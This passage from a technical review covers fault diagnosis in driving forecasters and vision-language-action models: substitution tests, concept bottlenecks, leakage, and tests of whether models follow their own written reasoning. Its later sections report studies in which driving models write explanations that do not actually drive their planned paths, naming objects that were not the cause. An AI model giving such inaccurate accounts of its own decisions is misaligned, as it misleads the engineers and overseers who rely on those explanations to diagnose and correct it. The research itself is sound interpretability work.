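Zheng and colleagues try to avoid this by using language models to analyse the recorded evidence. For each suspicious module, their system assesses whether its behaviour is the source of the failure, the result of an earlier fault, an attempt to compensate for one, or unrelated. It identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%), which is promising, but the sample is very small.

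In a forecaster such as Kuo and colleagues', the description is usually the first output that people can check, because nobody can tell by looking at the encoder's earlier list of numbers whether it is usable. The rule would therefore attribute every wrong word to the word generator, even when a fault in the map, the tracks or the encoder caused it. Orf and colleagues note that comparing a later stage with an earlier one works only if the earlier data are free of faults.

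### Two faults in the same forecast

When two things are wrong at once, the result of a substitution test can depend on which one the engineer corrects first. Suppose that a car kept its lane and slowed down for a queue. The model predicted a left turn and also greatly overestimated the speed, giving an error of 12 metres. Correcting only the description leaves 11 metres, because the path now goes straight but much too far. Correcting only the speed leaves 8 metres, and correcting both leaves 1 metre. The credit for the improvement is then as follows:

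| Order of correction | Removed by correcting the description | Removed by correcting the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 1 m | 10 m |
| Speed first | 7 m | 4 m |
| Average of the two orders | 4 m | 7 m |

By the formula above, the description accounts for about 8% of the error if the engineer corrects it first, and for 87.5% of the remaining error if the speed is already right. A fall from 12 to 11 metres can therefore also occur when the decoder follows the description correctly but a second fault keeps the error high. A plot of the new path would reveal this case, because the path would be straight.

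The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each value is the average effect of one correction over every possible order of making the corrections. *Causal Agent Replay* applies Shapley values to the steps of a language-model agent, and if two steps share responsibility equally, each receives half. The values divide the blame fairly, but they don't show which fixes would be enough. An engineer who fixed only the speed, which has the larger value, would still have an error of 8 metres.

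In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied how errors in different stages interact in a system that captions photographs. One stage lists words for what is in the picture, another writes candidate sentences from those words without access to the picture, and a third picks the best sentence. Paid workers corrected the output of a stage, the system continued from the corrected version, and other workers rated the captions. Correcting the word list improved the system by 18%, correcting the candidate sentences by 3%, and correcting the final choice by 27%, although the designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice. Nushi and colleagues also warn that if two neighbouring stages depend closely on each other, correcting either one alone may achieve nothing, while correcting both helps a great deal.

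A correction can even make the result worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption less accurate, because the sentence writer rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and mentioned a person instead. Similarly, correcting a forecaster's description could increase the trajectory error, in which case the share of error removed would be negative.

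The order of testing matters in a different way when a single fault passes through several stages. If perception mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object, correcting perception might prevent the crash, but so might correcting the forecast, since the correct forecast would replace the faulty one. Wan and colleagues' tool tests perception before prediction, so it would attribute the crash to perception. If it tested prediction first, it would attribute the crash to the forecaster. Correcting only the description is like testing only the later module, because the correction may fully fix the error even though the fault came from an earlier stage.

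### Wrong about the outcome without being at fault

An engineer who treats the recorded future as the correct answer, as this section has so far, could collect many mistaken left turns from a model that needs no repair. Suppose that 30% of cars in similar situations turn left and the rest go straight. A model that has learned this perfectly should output "TurnLeft" about 30% of the time. If it gives one description per scene, it will predict a left turn that doesn't happen in 21% of scenes (0.3 × 0.7) and miss a left turn that does happen in another 21%. With six independent samples per scene, about 88% of scenes will have at least one "TurnLeft" (1 − 0.7⁶), and in most of those the car will go straight.

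The substitution test does not solve this. In any of these scenes, replacing "TurnLeft" with "LaneKeep" may well cut the error from 12 to 1.5 metres. The test shows where the forecast departed from what happened, but it cannot show that the departure was a mistake.

Research on driving systems mostly avoids the question of whether an error could have been foreseen. Wan and colleagues' ideal predictor receives the true future, which no real forecaster could know. Wang and colleagues compare forecasts with the one future that occurred. In one of their examples, a car on the right cuts in after the prediction module forecast that it would stay in its lane, and they attribute the collision to prediction. Whether the module was at fault depends on whether the car's earlier motion showed any sign of the lane change. Sadeghi and colleagues explicitly assume that other road users behave deterministically.

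These choices are defensible in a simulator, where a script often fixes what the other cars will do. Wang and colleagues also predict only about half a second to a second ahead, which leaves little time for possible futures to diverge. Divergence is a much bigger problem for forecasts of three to eight seconds in real traffic.

Engineers can test whether the model's probabilities match how often cars actually turn. They can gather all the scenes in which the model gives a left turn a probability of about 30% and count how many of the cars turned left. If that probability is correct, 100 independent scenes will usually include between 21 and 39 left turns. A count of 10 would be good evidence that the model overestimates the probability of a left turn in such scenes. Detecting a smaller discrepancy, such as 5 percentage points, takes several hundred scenes.

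The probability of "TurnLeft" should come from the model's own estimate if it provides one. The proportion of samples with "TurnLeft" can be misleading, because training on best-of-N error rewards a model for covering several possibilities, including unlikely ones.

A model can get overall frequencies right and still have a fault. Suppose half the scenes involve a left-turn lane, where 60% of cars turn left, and the other half involve a lane where none do. A model that predicts a 30% chance of a left turn in every scene is right on average but wrong in both groups. Engineers therefore need to split the scenes by features such as lane type and speed. Finding that a model predicts left turns from lanes where they never happen is also far more useful than finding one failed forecast, because it shows which situations to investigate.

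An engineer can still identify a fault from a single scene if they have evidence other than the outcome. For example, an outdated map is wrong regardless of what the driver did next.

### Wrong only by an incomplete reference

Kuo and colleagues' filters left some applicable tokens out of the reference descriptions, so comparing predicted words with those references puts some good descriptions in the "wrong" row of the four-case table.

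An incomplete reference description also distorts the substitution test. Suppose a car slows down and turns left, the model predicts "SlowDown, TurnLeft", and the reference is only "SlowDown". Replacing the prediction with the reference removes a correct word. If the error then rises from 3 to 9 metres, the share of the error removed is −200%, and an engineer who trusted the reference might conclude that the decoder uses its input incorrectly.

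When rules compute the descriptions, an engineer can easily check each predicted token by running its filter on the recorded path. The engineer can then count a token as wrong only if the recording contradicts it, and use every token that applies as the reference. Captions written by people are harder to check. The car may have turned even if the annotator didn't mention it, and the recorded path alone cannot confirm or refute a stated reason such as a traffic light.

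## Can the trajectory be forced to follow the description, and at what cost?

Correcting a description is informative only if the trajectory depends on it. Developers can guarantee this with a bottleneck, in which the trajectory stage receives only the description. None of the forecasters described so far works this way, and one likely reason is that a short description leaves out much of what a model needs to predict an accurate path.

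### What an engineer can conclude from each connection

Let d̂ be the predicted description, d\* the reference description and y\* the recorded path. In a bottleneck the predicted path is f(d̂), and its error has an upper limit made of two parts:

distance(f(d̂), y\*) ≤ distance(f(d̂), f(d\*)) + distance(f(d\*), y\*)

The first part of the forecast error is how far the wrong words moved the path. The second is the error that remains with the right words. For example, if a car kept its lane but the model predicted "TurnLeft", the total error might be 12 metres, with the wrong word moving the path by 11 metres and an error of 1.5 metres remaining with the right word. If the predicted description was already right, the first part is zero. The engineer can then rule out the stages before the description and check the decoder or whether the vocabulary is detailed enough.

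With a bypass, the second part becomes distance(f(d\*, x), y\*), which also includes the effect of any fault in the input x. In Kuo and colleagues' forecaster, the description can correctly be "LaneKeep" while the predicted path bends left, because other features led the decoder to produce a turn.

In a parallel design, editing the description changes nothing, so the first part is always zero.

### How a concept bottleneck works

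*Concept Bottleneck Models* is the standard account of the strict design. A first network, g, predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and a second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts. The researchers tried this on knee X-rays, with ten findings and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and on photographs of birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and 200 species. They trained the two networks in three ways:

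- Independent training fits f to the true concepts and g to the concept labels, separately. In use, f receives g's predictions, which it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimizing the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, the model can distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

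| Model | X-ray grade (root mean squared error) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as parallel output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the findings contain most of the information needed to predict it. On bird images, every bottleneck model is less accurate than the model without concepts. The parallel design, which an engineer cannot correct, is the most accurate.

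The researchers then simulated an expert who corrects the concepts. Replacing two of the ten X-ray findings with the radiologists' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model had the lowest error, as one would expect, since its second network had trained on true concepts. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others.

Two of their other results are reasons for caution when using corrections to find faults. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's values no longer corresponded to their labels. An engineer could easily have concluded that the findings were not the problem. When the researchers simplified the second network, f, to a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though accuracy before correction was about the same,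 and they could not explain why. How much a correction helps therefore depends on the second network as well as on how wrong the concepts were.

The independent method would train a forecaster's trajectory decoder on reference descriptions, so that only recorded driving would determine how "TurnLeft" changes a path. Kuo and colleagues instead trained their word generator and decoder together.

Edits can also be useful when nobody knows the correct value. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) built game-playing agents whose actions depend on named concepts, such as a teammate's position. Overwriting those concepts hurt the performance of teams that had learned to coordinate, which distinguished them from teams whose members acted independently. An engineer could use the same method to test whether a forecast depends on "Yield Agent#2".

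### Information hidden in the numbers

Even a strict bottleneck can pass on information that the words don't express, a problem called leakage, because many models give the decoder probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's whole description is the probability of "TurnLeft", and an engineer reads anything above 0.5 as a left turn. If slow cars tend to get 0.6 and fast cars 0.9, the decoder can learn to draw a short path for 0.6 and a long one for 0.9. The forecasts improve, but the engineer reads "turn left" in both cases and cannot tell where the speed came from. Setting the probability to 1 by hand would also make the predicted car faster.

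Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily predicted concepts can carry information beyond their stated meaning. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. The two concepts in their bottleneck were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were always false, so a second network that received the true values could only guess whether a digit was odd, and would be right 50% of the time. When it received the predicted probabilities instead, it was right 69% of the time.

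The first network was trained without any information about odd and even numbers, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer. The leak came from the probabilities. The predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how closely the image resembles one, so it carries information about the digit's shape, which the second network used.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities ĉ add about the answer y when the yes-or-no concepts c are already known:

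leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, the first term is one bit because odd and even are equally likely given the concepts. An accuracy of 69% implies that at least 0.11 bits leaked.

Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks something the task needs. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined three independent properties, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They gave the bottleneck only two of the three and trained it jointly. It scored 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while a network given the true values of the same two properties scored 0.875. The bottleneck's two concept values also carried information about the third property. Similarly, if a forecaster's vocabulary covers turns but not speed, its values for turns might well carry information about speed.

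Three obvious remedies failed in these experiments. Training the first network separately did not prevent the leak in the digit example. Adding an unlabelled output for the missing property did not work reliably, because that output often represented something else. Forcing the concept outputs to be uncorrelated still left each one with information about the others.

Passing on only yes-or-no values works better. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back down to about 50% on test data whose concepts contain no information about the answer. The method averages these yes-or-no decisions over several randomly varied runs of the first network to preserve some uncertainty. The protection is incomplete, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the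 input.

A forecaster that passes on only words can't encode extra information in decimal places, but if its parts are trained together, it could still do so in the choice or order of words. For example, three different tokens can be arranged in six orders, enough to distinguish six speeds.

Leakage can help with diagnosis. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing the model's accuracy when the description uses probabilities with its accuracy when it uses yes-or-no values. If accuracy is much higher with probabilities, the vocabulary probably lacks something that matters to the forecast, and engineers can look for it.

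### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the named concepts will be inaccurate. He treats a bypass as a form of leakage and asks whether a model with one can still respond properly to corrections.

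His main example is bird identification with only 22 attributes. A strict bottleneck with independent training identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 attributes identified 73.3%. Normally a bypass this large makes corrections almost useless, because the second network can get what it needs from the unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a term to the training loss, which is the model's error in the answer when the true concepts replace the predicted ones:

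L_int = average of L(f(g(x) with true concepts), y)

With a strong weight on this term, the model's accuracy rose when he corrected its concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights matched those in the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the term. His explanation is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using a concept where it already is is simpler than encoding it again in the unlabelled numbers.

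This is good evidence that a model can have a bypass and still respond to corrections, but it is less helpful for explaining a particular failure. The 500 unlabelled numbers, which nobody can read, account for much of the model's accuracy, so they may account for many of its errors too. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then only partly explain a prediction, but replies that the concepts in a strict bottleneck can't fully explain its predictions either if the vocabulary is incomplete.

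That reply seems too hasty when the goal is diagnosis. If a strict bottleneck without leakage predicts the right concepts but the wrong answer, the fault is in either the second network or the vocabulary. If a model with a bypass does the same, the error could also come from anything in the input.

### Scene phrases for steering and following distance

It can be hard to tell how much accuracy a driving model loses when it is built around named concepts. An early example is *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which predicted a car's steering angle and its distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers collected 643 phrases, partly from GPT-3.5 and partly from existing scene descriptions, and scored how well each phrase matched each camera image. A network that processes sequences then made the prediction from these scores and from the car's past speed,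 steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead, which bypass the phrases.

The table gives average absolute errors on two datasets, Comma (mostly motorway driving) and nuScenes (urban driving). Distances are in metres.

| Image features | Steering, Comma | Distance, Comma | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
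| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| GapFormer, an earlier model | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The middle three rows use the same sequence network as the phrase model, but with image features that have no names. Echterhoff and colleagues call the phrase model competitive. On Comma, it clearly beats those three models on distance, but its steering error is about 12 to 23 times theirs. GapFormer does better than the phrase model in every column. Results with the unnamed features also vary widely, with an error of 26.5 metres in one case and 1.31 in another. Differences this large suggest that training details matter at least as much as whether the features have names, so we can't tell from the table how much accuracy a model loses by using readable concepts.

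The phrases may not be much of a restriction either. The CLIP image features consist of 512 numbers. If the phrase scores come from features of that size, nearly everything in those features can be recovered from 643 sufficiently varied scores. The later network could then use the scores as a re-encoded image, whatever the phrases mean.

The phrases also describe the present scene, such as a car close ahead in the same lane, so a wrong phrase would indicate a mistake in perception. A predicted description such as "TurnLeft" instead describes what happens next.

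### Named concepts carried into the future

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting*, come closer to a forecaster with a real bottleneck. Their model, TRACE, watches videos of people cooking or making drinks and predicts the activity in each of the next three short windows of video. It works as follows:

1. An image-and-text encoder scores the observed windows against 128 short phrases, such as "coffee grinder" or "filled mug", and the model converts each score to a value between 0 and 1.
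2. A network with a limited number of learned links adjusts each value, using only the most strongly linked concepts in the same window and in the window before.
3. The same kind of network predicts the 128 values for the next window. The activities predicted so far also influence them.
4. A linear classifier predicts the activity from the 128 values alone.
5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4 from its own predictions for the second and third windows.

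Each window builds on the one before, so an edit carries forward. When the researchers reduced "coffee grinder" to 0.1 in one video, the forecast for the second and third windows changed from adding coffee to no labelled activity. An engineer could similarly change "slowing down" at the first second of a traffic forecast and see how the rest of the forecast changes.

The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the third window on three datasets. The unconstrained forecasters use the same video features without named concepts.

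| Forecast | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, all windows | 67.4 | 42.9 | 38.7 |
| TRACE with the last observed concepts copied forward | 66.0 | 42.9 | 38.2 |
| Last true activity repeated | 62.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| TRACE, only where the activity changes | 21.0 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| Best unconstrained forecaster, only where it changes | 30.7 | 18.2 | 19.3 |

TRACE may be close to the unconstrained models overall, as Knab and colleagues describe it, but it trails them on all three datasets in the windows where the activity changes, which are the ones that require a forecast. The gap is about 10 points on BARISTA and 2 to 3 on the others. The unconstrained models also forecast these changes poorly. Repeating the last activity beats TRACE on two datasets, though this comparison is a little unfair because the rule is given the true label of the current activity, while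 TRACE has to work it out from the video.

The second row matters more for diagnosis because it shows that copying the last observed concepts forward works almost as well as predicting new ones. The predicted concepts may therefore contain little information about the future that the present ones don't.

The researchers also tried to correct wrong forecasts by replacing up to five of the 128 concepts in the first future window with values computed from the real video, using the correct answer to choose which ones. This corrected 20% of the wrong forecasts on BARISTA, 31% on Breakfast and 28% on MPII Cooking 2, and made no correct forecasts wrong. Similar edits to a version with unrestricted links between concepts corrected 5% to 8% and made a few correct forecasts wrong. Restricting the links therefore makes edits more effective and safer, but at least two-thirds of the wrong forecasts stayed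 wrong even with well-chosen edits. Five edits to the observed concepts, made without any information about the future, corrected only 1% to 4%.

It is less certain that the concept values track the concepts they are named after. A second AI model judged which concepts were present in the real frames. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, TRACE's values for the third window scored between 0.54 and 0.65 against those judgments. They scored 0.77 against one human annotator's labels, but on a small sample. An engineer who reads "filled mug" as a statement about the predicted scene would often be misled. The learned links are also unstable, since two training runs of the same model shared only 5% to 12% of their links.

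### What a few words leave out

A strict bottleneck loses far more when predicting trajectories than when predicting activities. Activities have names, so a list of named concepts can in principle be enough to predict them, but a trajectory consists of positions in metres. Suppose the decoder receives only "LaneKeep, MoveFast", and the cars that fit this description drive at anything from 10 to 20 metres per second. After three seconds they have covered between 30 and 60 metres. If all speeds are equally common, the best single guess is 45 metres, which is wrong by 7.5 metres on average. Six well-spaced guesses reduce the average error of the closest one to 1.25 metres, but leave no forecast for a possible turn if the model is limited to six.

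This loss of accuracy is avoidable, because the car's current speed is already in the model's input. The same is true of curvature. "TurnLeft" fits both a tight corner and a wide sweep across a large junction, and the map would have shown which one the road allows.

More words would help, for example one for each 2 m/s band of speed, but a description with enough of them is hardly easier to read than the coordinates.

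A fixed vocabulary also lacks words for some situations, such as a U-turn in the 2021 vocabulary. The filters that compute the reference descriptions would presumably label a U-turn "TurnLeft", because the car rotates left. If the model also predicted "TurnLeft" but forecast an ordinary left turn, the description would count as right and the path as wrong. An engineer would then suspect the decoder, although the fault lies in the vocabulary.

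Labels are another cost, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* names as the main drawback of the design. On X-rays, however, the paper found that the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the model without concepts. When experts already look at every example, recording a few findings may cost less than collecting four times as many images.

With recorded traffic, there is less work to save, and descriptions add work unless rules or another model can write them. Rules take little work but can only express what the people who wrote them thought of. Echterhoff et al. and Knab et al. both used automatic scoring against phrases, which needs no labels, but the weak agreement in TRACE shows that such scores can fail to match what the phrases mean.

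### When descriptions leave accuracy unharmed

Some models with descriptions are at least as accurate as models without them. Kuo and colleagues' forecaster improved slightly on its versions without descriptions, and Bae and colleagues' pedestrian model improved considerably when it also learned to answer questions. These results show that learning to produce descriptions doesn't reduce accuracy when the path doesn't have to rely on them. They don't establish that a bottleneck would be harmless, because the first model has a bypass and the second a parallel output.

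The X-ray model is the best example of a strict bottleneck that cost nothing. *Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a calculation that helps to explain when to expect this. In a simple linear setting with d inputs, k concepts and a very large training set, the bottleneck's avoidable error, as a share of that of a model without concepts, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of random noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the limit is about 18%. The bottleneck wins because it has far fewer relations to learn. But the calculation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. That is roughly true of a grade that doctors assign from ten findings, and plainly false of a path that depends on the car's exact speed.

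A bottleneck can also protect a model from misleading patterns. When the researchers gave each bird species its own type of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the model without concepts misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. A bottleneck might similarly help a forecaster that had learned that cars at one junction always turn left.

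One compromise would be to give the decoder the description and a few measurements, such as the current speed and the shape of the lanes. The description would select the manoeuvre, and the measurements would determine the details of the path. If the description was right but the path was wrong, an engineer would have only a short list of inputs to check. However, the decoder could still learn to infer a turn from the speed instead of the description, because a car that slows down before a junction is more likely to turn. Developers would have to run substitution tests on many scenes to find out whether the decoder still predicts that a slowing car will stay in its lane when the description is "LaneKeep".

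## Do current driving models act on the reasoning they write?

A model with a bypass may ignore its own description and still output a path that agrees with it. The most thorough tests of this have been on driving VLAs, which write text about the scene before they plan their own car's path. In one test scene, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 came up behind a stopped truck, wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane", and then output a list of future positions for the car.

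The model may have written the sentence without relying on the truck, or chosen the path without relying on the sentence, although a reader would naturally assume otherwise. Researchers have now tested for both possibilities.

These models plan rather than forecast, so the results apply to forecasting only by analogy. But their design resembles that of a forecaster with a bypass.

### Five edits to the text

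Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran substitution tests on four driving VLAs. The researchers, who work at KAIST, a South Korean university, let each model write its text, edited the text, and had the model compute the path again from the same images and the same random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

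- Delete: they removed the text.
- Filler: they replaced it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- Mistake: another language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- Negate: a fixed template reversed the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the path was clear.
- Swap: they inserted the decision from a different scene.

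A path can shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

The distance is the average displacement error (ADE) between two paths from the same model, so it doesn't depend on the recorded drive. For scale, the paper also reports how far the path moved when the model's cameras were blanked. The table gives the average effects in metres on the DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 events) datasets.

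| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Mistake | Negate | Swap | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

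In AutoVLA and ORION, the path depends more on whether the text is there than on what it means. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by 15.65% of the camera effect on average, while changing the decision in the text moved it by 3.26%. Some of the larger effect may only be a reaction to unusual input, because these models normally have a full text when they compute a path.

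Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its sentence. The three edits that changed its decision moved the path by 14.48% to 19.46% of the camera effect. But deleting the sentence had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. A likely explanation is that the sentence usually repeats what the model has already inferred from the images and the car's motion, so removing it loses little, while a contradictory sentence adds new information. If so, the text can influence the path even though it isn't what normally determines it.

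Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as the later model but lacks its additional reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Its path changed when the decisions were rewritten, but hardly at all when they were negated or swapped. The extra training may have made the path depend more on the text, although one pair of models is little evidence for that.

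How far the path would move if a model followed its text completely is hard to estimate, because it depends on the edit. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the edit changes "keep going" to "stop". A car that braked evenly to a halt over five seconds would be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 metres behind its original path at the end of each second, an average of 11 metres. An effect of 0.64 metres would then mean that the text had little influence on the path. But if the edit changed a small nudge to the right into a small nudge to the left, 0.64 metres could be most of the possible difference. An average over both kinds of scene doesn't distinguish these cases, and blanking the cameras doesn't show how far the path would move if the model followed its text completely. The distances also don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

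Ignoring a false sentence can also be good driving. If the images show a pedestrian and the edited text claims the road is clear, the car should stop. Diagnosis, however, depends on whether the text affected the path at all, and in these tests its effect was usually small.

### Matching the path and causing it

Text that has little influence on a path can still describe it correctly. To check this, Manalu and colleagues took scenes where the unedited text said the car would go left or right and looked at whether the path ended on that side.

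| Model and dataset | Text and path agree | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agree on the direction, but the text seems to have little effect on the path. Its "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM typically end about 7 metres apart, but rewriting the decision moved the endpoint on average only 0.39 metres more than paraphrasing it did. The comparison is rough because that average includes scenes where the rewrite changed only the speed. Even so, the most plausible explanation is that the same input features produce both the text and the path.

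Text like this can help an engineer notice a failure but mislead them about its cause. Suppose AutoVLA writes "turn left" and turns left where it should have gone straight. The text correctly describes the mistaken turn, so an engineer could use it to find similar failures among thousands of drives. But if the engineer then trained the model to write "go straight" in such scenes, the car might still turn left.

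By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responds more to changes in meaning than that of any other model in the study, yet its direction words predict where the path ends no better than chance. The path may therefore be responding mainly to words about speed, whose effect ADE does not separate from that of direction words.

The direction test may also be unfair to the Alpamayo models, whose sentences often describe small nudges. On a road that bends to the right with a radius of 300 metres, a car that stays in its lane is about 6 metres to the right of its original line after 60 metres. If it nudges 1 metre to the left, it is still about 5 metres to the right, and the test counts a correct sentence as wrong. A car that passes a stopped truck and returns to its lane may also end up on either side of its original line.

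Bends alone probably can't explain the result. If roads bend left and right equally often regardless of the text, a bend large enough to decide the endpoint will make it disagree with the text half the time. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 follows its text perfectly in all other scenes. Agreement would be 75% if half the roads had such bends. More than nine in ten roads would need them to lower agreement to 54%, the top of the plausible range for 71 out of 155. Nudges that end before the path does could account for some of the remaining disagreement.

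A better test would change "left" to "right" in the same scene and compare the sideways positions of the two paths. The bend affects both paths in the same way, so it would largely cancel out.

### Removing the object that the text names

If the truck was the reason for nudging right, the model should behave differently without it. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models by removing the object named in the text from the camera images. They marked the object in every frame, checked the masks by hand, and used an image-editing model to fill in the background and remove shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which the object was still recognizable or the edit left obvious damage. They had between 104 and 164 objects per model, and the model produced new text and a new path for each.

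The new text never described the missing object as still there, so the text evidently depends on what the cameras show.

The paths were less consistent with the written reasoning. With the truck gone, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The truck was therefore probably not the reason for the original path, although the model had named it in its original sentence. The researchers inspected all the outputs but give only examples of such disagreements, not a rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

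### Paths that follow past motion

If the path does not come from the text, it may come from the car's recent motion, since a car that has been turning for the last second will probably keep turning for the next. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving VLA on about 50,000 samples of real driving, leaving out a different part of the input or output each time. The table gives planning scores for three-second paths, where higher is better. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own planned path, but other road users do not react to it.

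| Version | Score on recorded drives | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Written reasoning, but no motion data or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither training the model to reason nor showing it the road made a noticeable difference. Song and colleagues propose the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, which holds that the reasoning text is a by-product of training and that the path comes mainly from the car's speed, recent positions and route.

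They also replaced the decision in the finished text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score on recorded drives fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is a substitution test on a single fixed model, although Manalu and colleagues describe the earlier work as comparing only separately trained models. The test is less sensitive than theirs, because a path can move without its score changing much.

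In another experiment, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre changed direction with the history and was now wrong, but in every sample they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction. An engineer who saw this in a real failure would at least know that the model had described the scene correctly, and could then check the motion data.

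The hypothesis probably applies less strongly to harder driving. Over three seconds, speed and recent positions largely determine where a car will be, so neither images nor reasoning can add much. A single image also gives little information about speed, so almost any planner would do badly without motion data. Planning a longer path past an obstacle that has just appeared would better test whether the text contributes anything.

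The risk that a model will ignore its own words is at least as great in forecasting. Kuo and colleagues' forecaster also predicts only three seconds ahead, so it could produce many good paths without using the words it generates.

### Explaining causes and planning paths

A different approach is to ask whether models that understand a scene better also plan better. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about why a car behaves as it does in 850 recorded scenes. It divides the visible objects into three groups. An active object, such as a green light, affects the car now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian standing beside a crossing, could soon affect it. A distractor, such as a parked car on the far side of the road, has no plausible influence. The questions include whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

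A language model drafted a map of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the usable maps. The finished questions seem reliable, since a check of 365 found errors in 0.82%.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, had the highest accuracy at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. The best driving VLA reached 69.3%, and four of the ten scored below chance. Those low scores are partly due to answer formatting, because any answer the scoring program could not parse counted as wrong.

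Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (r = −0.1). The researchers conclude that the two abilities are separate. They may be, but with only 13 models the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether text affects the path within one of them, because a model could follow its own text and still have a poor understanding of traffic.

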